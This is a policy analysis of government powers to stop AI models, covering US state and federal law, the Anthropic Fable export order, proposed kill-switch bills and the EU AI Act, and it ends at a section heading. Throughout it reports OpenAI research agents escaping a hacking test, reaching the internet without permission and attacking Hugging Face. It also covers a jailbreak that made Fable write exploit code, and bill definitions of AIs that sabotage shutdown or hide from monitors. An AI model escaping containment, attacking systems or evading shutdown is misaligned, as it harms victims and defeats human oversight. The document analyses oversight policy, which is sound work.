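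California's governor can proclaim a state of emergency when conditions put people or property within the state in extreme peril, and the law lists cyberterrorism as one such condition. The governor may then exercise all the state's police power in the affected area and commandeer private property, which might include a data center, as long as the state pays for it. No governor seems to have tried this with a software company, and officials who took over a data center would still need its engineers to find the right program. The peril also has to be in California. If the login agent ran there but disabled dispatch systems only in other states, California's governor would have no grounds to use these powers, even though they would be more useful than any other governor's.

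The governors of the affected states could declare their own emergencies and borrow specialists under the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which every state has joined. The compact helps restore logins, but it doesn't let a governor give orders to a company in another state.

Regulators can act faster where a company needs their permission to operate. In October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car knocked her into its path. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, effective immediately. The suspension applied only in California, but Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide two days afterward. One state's order can therefore have national consequences if a company decides that operating elsewhere is too risky.

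No state licenses general-purpose AI agents in this way. A state health department could perhaps order a hospital it licenses to disconnect the login agent. It would have to do this hospital by hospital and would need another agency's help with the county dispatch systems.

State consumer protection laws generally let an attorney general ask a court to order a firm to stop an unlawful business practice, and a judge can grant a temporary restraining order within a day if the case is urgent enough. A firm that sells to a state's hospitals can probably be sued there even if its offices are elsewhere. This may be an affected state's best legal tool against an uncooperative out-of-state firm. It suits an outage that lasts for days, but an agent that does its damage in an hour will have finished before lawyers have identified the firm and gathered evidence.

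Attorneys general more often act after an incident has ended. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The attack had ended 126 days earlier, so the suit could not help contain it.

The suit may still affect how developers respond next time. Whether the attack was foreseeable will probably depend on what OpenAI knew from earlier warnings, including the June 27 alert. If ignoring such an alert can lead to a costly judgment, developers have more reason to stop a suspicious test. Because a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, the case could also produce the first detailed outside account of how OpenAI responded, which METR did not examine, though that might take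 years.

### Whether federal law should displace state law

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and directed the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept those laws. The order could not override state laws by itself, and New York and Illinois both completed AI safety laws in 2026.

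The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would replace state rules on incident reporting and audits with federal ones, which the order could not do. In November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a revision that would make the federal rules a minimum. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 72 hours, for example, Illinois could still require a report within 24 hours under the revision, but not under a law that replaced state rules. The revision would also let Illinois keep its audits if they were stricter than the federal ones.

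OpenAI supports a single national standard. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, describes the company's "reverse federalism" strategy, in which states would pass similar laws to create a national standard in practice until Congress acts. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argues that a patchwork of laws would confuse consumers, be hard to enforce and divert money from safety, especially at small companies. He also argues that states should not have to manage major national security risks, because federal experts have the classified information and technical capacity to do it better.

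Lehane published this on July 15, two days after OpenAI's agents had stopped attacking Hugging Face and five days before OpenAI realized they were responsible. OpenAI has a commercial interest in answering to one regulator, but the case for a national rule doesn't depend on saving developers money. A national office could combine reports from ten states, notice that the victims shared a vendor and tell the vendor. A single rule could also spare the vendor contradictory orders from different states.

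All of this requires a working national office. The general federal rule on reporting cyber incidents is still unfinished, and CISA, which would receive the reports, is short of staff. If Congress removed the state duties before a federal replacement was ready, developers might not have to report their most serious incidents to anyone. The best argument for state authority is that a second office, though inefficient while the first one works, is essential if the first is short of staff or its leaders would rather not act. States have also moved faster than Congress. As Lehane acknowledges, California established the basic disclosure rules, New York showed that a second state could adopt them, and Illinois added independent audits.

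Trahan's approach would keep that backup but give engineers more paperwork during an emergency, when they have the least time for it. A shared form that went to every office entitled to a report would remove much of the duplication. Developers would still object to having several regulators who could interpret the same event differently.

Either version of the bill could leave open who responds to an incident. Congress could standardize reports and audits while leaving governors' emergency powers alone, or it could leave state regulation in place and give one federal official the power to stop an agent. The bill's wording could affect whether governors can use their emergency powers. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI systems, with exceptions for some general laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. If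 it had become law, a firm might have argued that a governor's emergency order to shut down its agent was a restriction on AI. A judge might have rejected the argument, but by then the dispatch systems would perhaps have been down for a day. A sentence in the law preserving state emergency powers would prevent that dispute.

### What exercises and planning studies found

In a series of exercises called "Day After AGI", RAND tested how senior officials might handle a much worse incident. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that can match people at most intellectual work. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of one scenario, held over two months beginning in spring 2025. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four groups, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled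 the rest. Participants played members of the committee of cabinet-level officials that advises the president on national security.

In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

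In every run, participants struggled with attribution because the best responses to different culprits conflicted. They wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if China was responsible, but wanted China's help in locking down networks if an AI agent was. They found several measures that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised. A government could prepare those measures in advance and use them while the investigation continued.

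Participants also doubted that the government could carry out a shutdown. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or how to turn off some systems without turning off all of them, and they expected to depend on the companies that made and ran the equipment. They wanted a detailed plan but thought the United States had not done the work needed to write one.

The exercises provide less evidence about what happens when no one is clearly in charge. RAND put a committee in charge from the start, with a facilitator playing the national security adviser, so nobody had to work out who should call the meeting. The serving officials came from the Defense, State, Treasury and Commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. RAND's list does not include Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, or any state government. An exercise that began with a hospital technician and a county dispatcher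 would better test who takes charge. The results come from observers' notes on small groups, and RAND adjusted the scenario slightly between runs. They are useful for finding gaps in a plan but can't show how often officials would make a particular choice.

A separate RAND report from July 2025, by Somani and colleagues, found that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and that developers' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a risk. Detection relied mainly on developers' testing and monitoring, with little independent checking. The report recommended a shared definition, escalation procedures and regular drills. The federal practices of October 2026 have since defined a control incident, but they do not include a common severity scale that officials could use to decide when to take over.

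In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps more systematically. They collected 28 scenarios involving loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks, and listed 65 capabilities a government might need, such as containing a deployed AI system. For each pairing of scenario and capability, raters asked whether the capability would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They then scored how much it would change the outcome and what harm it might do to others.

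The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and at most two people rated each one, so its numbers are illustrative. Twelve of the 13 would generally need preparation before the crisis. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13, with no substitutes. If a government had a 90 percent chance of having each of those 12 ready, and the chances were independent, it would have all 12 ready only 28 percent of the time. Real chances are probably linked, since a government that prepares one capability is likely to prepare others, but the calculation shows how a response can fail even when each part looks fairly reliable.

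The pilot's finding about ownership covers only the United Kingdom. The Cabinet Office led a 2026 review of all 23 of the country's emergency response capabilities, but Mengesha and colleagues found no body named as responsible for working out what AI crises would require across departments. This is a gap in planning, and someone in Britain might still take charge during an incident. The finding also can't show that federalism causes such gaps, because the United Kingdom is not a federation.

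Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis beforehand, which takes few resources. Their very limited ratings suggest that a lead agency that could only convene people, not give orders, would be useful in most crises but would seldom end one. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. A stricter rule counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis without causing major harm to others. Under that rule, mobilizing institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios and containing a deployed AI system in 32 percent.

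## Government power to order an AI model stopped

The US government appears to have used a stop order against a commercial AI model only once. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone that night. Commerce lifted the order on June 30. The department wanted to prevent misuse and had no incident to contain, but the case is the best evidence of what happens when an official orders a developer to stop.

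### The order against Anthropic

Fable and Mythos are versions of the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive security work.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models. |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. ET | Anthropic receives the order. It withdraws both models late that evening. |
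| June 23 | Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sues the government. |
| June 26 | Commerce lets certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. |
| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the order. |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access. |

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the result as a working cyber weapon. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model and that the company had refused.

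Anthropic complied with the directive but objected, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It considered the vulnerabilities minor and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also argued that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over one narrow example would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone.

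Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company later tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had the most at stake in this result, but it is specific enough for others to check. The company still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the order, he cited the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. On this evidence, the government may have forced Anthropic to fix a serious flaw, or it may have dropped an order it should never have issued.

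### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict physical goods and technical information. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. The department can immediately require a company to get a license for a particular export by sending it a private "is-informed" letter. It has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

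The letter cited two grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation covering items that might reach a military intelligence service in a country of concern, such as China or Russia.

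Neither legal basis fits easily. The Commerce Department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. A regulation about particular countries is also an odd basis for excluding all foreigners, including Anthropic's foreign staff.

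Rozenshtein, a law professor writing three days after the order, still thought the government plausibly had the authority to issue it. Model weights are the clearest example of controlled technology, but Fable's weights never left Anthropic's servers. A control on them would therefore have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the jailbreak, but not ordinary users. Commerce could also argue that instructions for a cyberattack are controlled technology whether a person or a model writes them. The case for banning all foreign use would then depend on whether Fable's filters worked, which the two sides disputed.

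No court ruled on the government's legal theory, because Legion dropped its suit once access returned. Its lawyer said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government could use the same theory again, and it is unclear whether a court would uphold it.

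### Speed, precision and review

*Fortune* reported the shutdown at 12:25 a.m. (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*), so it took at most about seven hours from the letter's arrival. Acting quickly was easy in this case because the developer obeyed and no one had to work out who made Fable or where it ran.

The Commerce order was much less precise. Commerce wanted to exclude foreigners but also excluded every American customer. Organizations using Mythos to defend critical infrastructure lost access, and Commerce took two weeks to restore it for some of them. Restricting who may use a model is also a poor way to contain a malfunctioning agent. If Commerce had sent OpenAI the same letter on July 8, as OpenAI's agents reached the public internet, American engineers could legally have kept the test running.

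Review was the weakest part of the process. Commerce issued the order, judged Anthropic's response and decided when to withdraw the controls. It did not publish the June 12 letter, so outsiders could not compare the stated reason with the evidence. Legion took 11 days to file suit, and the order ended a week later.

### Two bills from July 2026

On July 23, two days after OpenAI told the public about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, members of the House introduced two bills that would give the government explicit power to stop AI models.

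Section 8 of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. California's SB 53 uses nearly the same definition. Anthropic has proposed a bill with a similar threshold that would also leave the decision to the Commerce Department, judging by the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*.

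The secretary would have to begin with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination and last up to 45 days. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary found in writing that there was no time. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide the case and would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would require a full written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it with a new finding each time.

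Orders can be narrow. The secretary could restrict particular users, uses or channels of access, or ban a model only while it lacks a stated safeguard. In June, such an order could have required Anthropic to block one kind of request until the new filter was ready.

The bill would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This exclusivity clause does not mention governors. A developer could ask a court to block an order that bypassed the section. The clause would protect companies from contradictory federal orders, but no other federal official could step in if the commerce secretary hesitated.

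The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House bill, would give the secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA's director, the power to order an AI model stopped. The published text does not mention the attack by OpenAI's agents. It is dated July 13, before OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked anyone. The sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, cited the attack when they introduced the bill, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

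An order under this bill requires a "covered incident" that has already occurred outside testing. There are four kinds:

- an AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
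- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions without permission

Three of the four require no damage, so this trigger can apply to much smaller events than the FRONTIER Act's trigger can. But the bill does not let officials order a stop before an incident has happened.

The AI Kill Switch Act would also require covered companies to maintain, before any emergency, the ability to stop a model from running, cut off all users, suspend a single account and shut the system down. Homeland Security would have to consider requiring gentler measures as well, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

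| Question | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Commerce secretary, after consulting an under secretary for AI security | Homeland security secretary, through CISA's director, after consulting the commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| On what trigger? | An imminent catastrophic risk, even if no harm has occurred | A covered incident that has occurred |
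| How fast? | Binding when the developer receives it, without prior notice if there is no time | No waiting period or prior hearing; no fixed deadline for the company to finish |
| Who can reverse it? | The secretary, or a federal court in Washington once there is a final order; otherwise it expires after 45 or 90 days | The secretary, if the company petitions within 48 hours, or a federal appeals court if it files within 60 days; no expiry date |
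| Maximum penalty for disobeying | $10 million per violation per day, plus prison for willful violations | $20 million per day |

Appeals are faster under the AI Kill Switch Act than under the FRONTIER Act. The secretary has five days to answer a petition, and silence counts as a refusal. If the June order had been issued under this bill, Anthropic could have had an answer by June 19. A hearing under the FRONTIER Act might have taken until mid-July, two weeks after the real order ended. Anthropic could also have applied to have the order rescinded, and the secretary would have had to decide within 14 days. Under either bill, the first appeal goes to the official who issued the order.

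### The July incident under each bill

Even if both bills had been law before OpenAI's agents began misbehaving, the AI Kill Switch Act might not have applied. Its definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack on Hugging Face began in a test of hacking ability. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so officials could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped onto the internet. OpenAI could reply that the run was still "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

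The other obstacle is that the bill covers only companies that offer the technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. OpenAI earns far more than that from its products, but most of the damage in July came from an unreleased research model. Homeland Security could close this gap by rule, because the bill requires it to update the definition every year.

If Homeland Security won both arguments, the outcome would depend on when OpenAI recognized that it had a covered incident, because the bill gives companies 15 days to report one. OpenAI staff noticed agents reaching the internet without permission around May 26. A report on that event would have been due around June 10, a month before the attack, and an order to cut the agents off from the internet could then have prevented the attack. But if OpenAI had first recognized a covered incident on July 5, when it found that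 agents controlled its internal software store, the report would have been due on July 20, a week after the attack ended.

The FRONTIER Act has neither gap, because it covers development and internal use, and section 8 makes no exception for tests. But the commerce secretary has to find a risk of harm on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In early July, OpenAI's agents were breaking rules inside its own network, and the secretary would have struggled to explain how that could lead to so much harm. By July 20 the case was stronger, because the agents had broken into a company whose models and datasets many others use. As far as anyone knows, the attack itself caused harm far below that threshold, but the secretary only has to find a risk of harm on that scale.

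The secretary could therefore have issued a provisional order on July 20 or 21, but could also reasonably have declined out of caution. An order issued that late could have brought forward the full halt of the research model by a few days at most.

The AI Kill Switch Act could have helped more with the cleanup, because OpenAI had overlooked one version of the model when it shut down the others. The bill requires Homeland Security to verify a shutdown through an audit, system data or an inspection. Inspectors might have found the remaining version sooner if they knew OpenAI's systems well enough to look in the right place. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has no similar requirement.

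### The bills since November

On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger. Under the proposal, states could adopt stronger protections.

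The outline had become a discussion draft by early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Under the draft, the commerce secretary could order a model stopped almost as soon as the bill became law. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. An evaluator at OpenAI might have seen the June alert, which could have mattered in July. But most of the bill's measures, including the evaluators, would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the secretary could stop a model but would not have the evaluators, who are the most likely to notice a problem.

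Hashim and colleagues count three serious federal bills: the SAFE AI Act, Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. All three would let the government block dangerous models through a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act but has not formally joined the revision.

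None of them had become law by early December 2026. In September, senators were also negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Those talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

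### The argument for a stop power

The argument for giving an official this power rests on four premises:

1. The model is the source of the harm.
2. Its developer can stop it.
3. The government will know about the danger in time.
4. A mistaken order does less harm than a delay.

A model can contribute to harm without being the part worth stopping. If many models can do the same thing, a person who wants to misuse one will switch to another. The earlier rule was that stopping pays when the probability of harm times the preventable loss exceeds the cost, or p × L > C. If s is the share of that loss that would happen anyway through other models, the condition becomes

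p × L × (1 − s) > C

In the earlier example, a $20 million stop was worth its cost if the chance of a $1 billion loss was above 2 percent. If 90 percent of the harm would happen even with the stop, that chance would have to be above 20 percent. Anthropic's tests suggest that close to 100 percent of the harm from the technique in the Amazon report would have happened anyway, in which case stopping Fable prevented almost none of it.

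The objection has less force in a control incident. A malfunctioning agent does not normally switch to a different model, so stopping the one it runs on usually stops the agent. There are exceptions, as in July, when agents running on another OpenAI model used keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. In the login case, the administrator rights are as much a source of the problem as the model, so suspending the login firm's account or removing the agent's rights at each hospital would work as well as shutting down the whole model, with far less disruption.

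Whether a developer can stop its model depends mostly on where the model runs. Anthropic needed hours at most to stop its model. OpenAI needed longer because it did not have a complete list of what was running. That delay is a good argument for the AI Kill Switch Act's duty to maintain a shutdown capability. A company that has practiced a shutdown can also carry one out without waiting for an order.

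A government mostly cannot stop an open-weight model by ordering its developer to stop it. To address this, the FRONTIER Act extends each order to modified versions of the model and to anyone who knowingly acts together with the developer. That could bind a cloud company that hosts the model for its developer. It probably would not bind someone unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded the weights, and officials would have trouble finding that person anyway. A stop power is therefore strongest against companies that keep their weights private. Supporters can fairly reply that those companies run many of the most capable models, and that a power can be worth having even if it does not work against everyone. But a stop power may push some users toward models that nobody can recall.

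The third premise has the weakest evidence. Commerce knew about the Fable jailbreak within three days of the model's release because Amazon told senior officials. But nobody in government knew which company's agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. The cases differed because outside researchers could test Fable, while only OpenAI could see its own research environment.

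Both July bills try to improve this, but slowly. Under the FRONTIER Act, independent auditors who find that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the secretary within 72 hours. That could help with a danger that builds over weeks, but it is too slow for an agent that spreads in an hour. The official must also be able to interpret the evidence. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, that job would fall to CISA, which has little expertise in AI models. Commerce has more, but the June dispute suggests that expertise does not guarantee agreement on the facts. Anthropic reports that the department's own AI center tested Fable's safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, even before the new filter.

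The fourth premise depends on who relies on the model. If a hospital uses it to check prescriptions and a water utility uses it to read alarms, a sudden shutdown could hurt patients or leave the utility's staff unable to see a fault, though neither organization did anything wrong. The harm would be greatest where people had stopped maintaining the system that the model replaced.

The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses the risk to users who depend on a stopped model. Homeland Security must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the general rules, and an order must be proportionate to the incident. The bill does not expressly require officials to check who depends on the model before they issue an order, but it requires the company to notify users as soon as practicable afterward. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act does not mention dependent users, though the secretary could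 exempt them. In June, Anthropic's other models stayed available, which probably limited the damage. A hospital that had tested its software with an older model could switch to it in minutes, so a duty to keep a fallback would make almost any stop order safer.

How long a mistaken order lasts also matters. Federal grid security orders last at most 15 days, and Australia's cyber interventions last at most 20 days. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days, which seems long for a decision an official may make without notice and on preliminary evidence.

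### Political misuse and due process

An official could also use a stop order to punish a company, as Anthropic already had reason to suspect in June. In February and March 2026, after a dispute over how the military would use Anthropic's AI, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. Later in March, Judge Rita Lin halted the measures as political retribution that violated the First Amendment, according to Raw Story's *Trump's bid to blacklist Anthropic as national security threat*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report.

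Other judges were more deferential. In April, a court refused to pause a Defense Department declaration that the company was a supply-chain risk, because it did not want to manage how the military obtains AI during a conflict (ruling quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). Lin's court, the US District Court for the Northern District of California, later reviewed the government's evidence for its actions and wrote, "The record is slim" (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

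Hegseth celebrated the June export order, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. This doesn't prove that Commerce was retaliating, since Amazon's researchers had found a real jailbreak and the department lifted the order after 18 days. But with no published letter and no stated standard, Commerce could not easily show that it would have treated another company the same way.

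The FRONTIER Act would improve on this in several ways. The secretary would have to describe the danger and state what would end the order, and Congress would receive a copy within three days. The public would see final orders, with some redactions, but the bill does not require the secretary to publish provisional ones.

The bill's limits on court review are harder to defend. No court could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, so a secretary could apparently shut down a model for 45 days, let the order lapse and never have to justify it to a judge. The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8 or the secretary's authority is unconstitutional. That exception may not cover a claim that a particular order was retaliation, even though Lin ruled for Anthropic on that ground. The AI Kill Switch Act lets a company go to an appeals court immediately, but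 its orders have no expiry date, so a company that loses there might have no other way to get the order lifted.

The government could also avoid the exclusivity clause fairly easily, because the clause applies only when imminent catastrophic risk is at least a substantial part of the government's reason. The June letter relied on the danger that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models, and a future secretary could cite the same danger to use export controls again.

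The government may not need an order to restrict a model. According to Mayer Brown, another developer released new models on June 26 to only a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Declaring such a request unenforceable would change little, since the company had agreed to it. Informal pressure also leaves no written finding for Congress or a court to examine.

Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Congress could bring the process closer to that standard without slowing emergency orders by having a judge review each provisional order within a few days, while the model stays off. The hearing could be closed if the evidence is secret. The review would do no harm if the evidence held up, and if it didn't, hospitals and other customers would get the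 model back weeks earlier.

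## AI incidents that cross national borders

When the US Commerce Department restricted Fable in June 2026, Anthropic withdrew the model from customers in every country that night. Foreign governments had no say in the decision and could not have ordered Anthropic to restore access. An American governor facing an out-of-state developer can appeal to the federal government, but countries have no higher government to appeal to. A government's power over an agent depends mostly on which control points are in its territory.

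### Who can order and who has to ask

| Situation | Whom a government can order | Whom it has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The developer is abroad and the harm is at home | Victims, network operators and local businesses running the agent | The developer and its government |
| The developer is at home and the harm is abroad | The developer, if a law allows it | The victims and their governments, for evidence |
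| An open-weight model runs in many countries | Anyone running or hosting a copy on its territory | Every other government with copies on its territory |

Suppose the login firm is in Ohio and its agent locks out hospitals in Ontario. Canadian officials could help the hospitals remove the agent's administrator rights, but they would have to ask the firm or the US government to switch it off for everyone. They might not know whom to call, because the United States has no lead agency for AI incidents. Formal requests under legal assistance treaties are meant for criminal evidence and often take months.

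When OpenAI's agents left thousands of edits on a dormant German programming wiki, German authorities could have approached whoever ran the wiki, but the agents were running at an American company. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that outside researchers, not OpenAI or European regulators, discovered the edits. Nobody could have sent OpenAI a request about the edits until those researchers found them.

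In the Ontario incident, American officials could easily reach the firm, but current law probably gives them no power to stop its agent, and they would have little political reason to hurry while the victims were Canadian. International law gives them some reason to act. In 1949 the International Court of Justice ruled, in a case about mines off the Albanian coast, that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. But this duty would apply only if officials knew about the agent, and governments disagree about how far it covers computer networks.

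No government can stop every copy of an open-weight model, but the websites that distribute models offer some control. In July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, was examining a research report's claim that one such site, Hugging Face, gave people access to tools for making sexual images without consent (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). Removing a model from a site makes it harder to find but doesn't stop existing copies from running.

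The WannaCry worm of 2017 is a more hopeful precedent. It disrupted hospitals across England and hit more than 200,000 computers worldwide until a young researcher found a kill switch (Chatham House, *In the face of growing AI cyber threats*, 2026). No government had to order a response. But the switch was in the worm's code, and responders can't count on finding one in the next program.

### What the EU can order

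The EU has much more power over foreign developers than most governments do. Its AI Act covers companies outside the EU that offer their models there, and most of them must appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Under *Article 93* (AI Act Service Desk), the Commission may "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, but a company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

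National market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale are safe and legal, supervise most AI systems built on the models. Amendments the European Union adopted in July 2026 gave the AI Office exclusive authority over systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and over systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine on August 31, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). National authorities still supervise some systems built on their maker's own model, including those in medical devices and those that help keep water or electricity supplies safe.

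The login agent would therefore fall under national authorities if the login firm built it on another company's model, but under the AI Office if OpenAI sold it directly. A hospital whose logins have stopped working may not know which case applies.

The same amendments postponed some of the Act's rules, so several of the powers now exist without much to enforce.

| Power | Who holds it | Status in December 2026 |
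|---|---|---|
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Commission, through the AI Office | In force since August 2, 2026 |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall other AI systems | National authorities, or the AI Office for its two groups | In force since August 2, 2026, but only for breaches of rules that already apply |
| Enforce safety requirements for high-risk uses, such as critical infrastructure | Same | From December 2, 2027 |
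| Enforce safety requirements for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Same | From August 2, 2028 |

The delay matters because a national authority normally has to find that a system breaks the Act before it can order a correction. The Act already bans some practices and requires some systems to disclose that they are AI, but the login agent broke none of these rules. Even in December 2027, high-risk systems already on sale will be exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The duty to report serious incidents also covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect for now. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report, and OpenAI has filed a report on the German wiki edits, according to The Next Web.

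The Commission has used its powers over models fairly quickly. Before August it could only ask foreign developers to cooperate, and Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament about Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (IAPP, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other companies, according to a Euronews report relayed in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under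 human direction’* (2026).

The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement of the EU AI Act began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The duties for the most capable models begin when a developer puts a model on the market, and OpenAI says it never released the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that the exemption ended when the agents reached the internet.

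Even a clear legal victory might not stop an agent, because a model withdrawn from the EU market can still run on a server in Texas and hack a hospital in Lyon. AI Office inspectors can enter a company's premises only inside the EU. The EU's main leverage against an agent already causing harm from abroad is the threat to a developer's European income. That threat could persuade OpenAI to act within hours, but it would not stop an agent whose operator has no European business.

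### One incident in three member states

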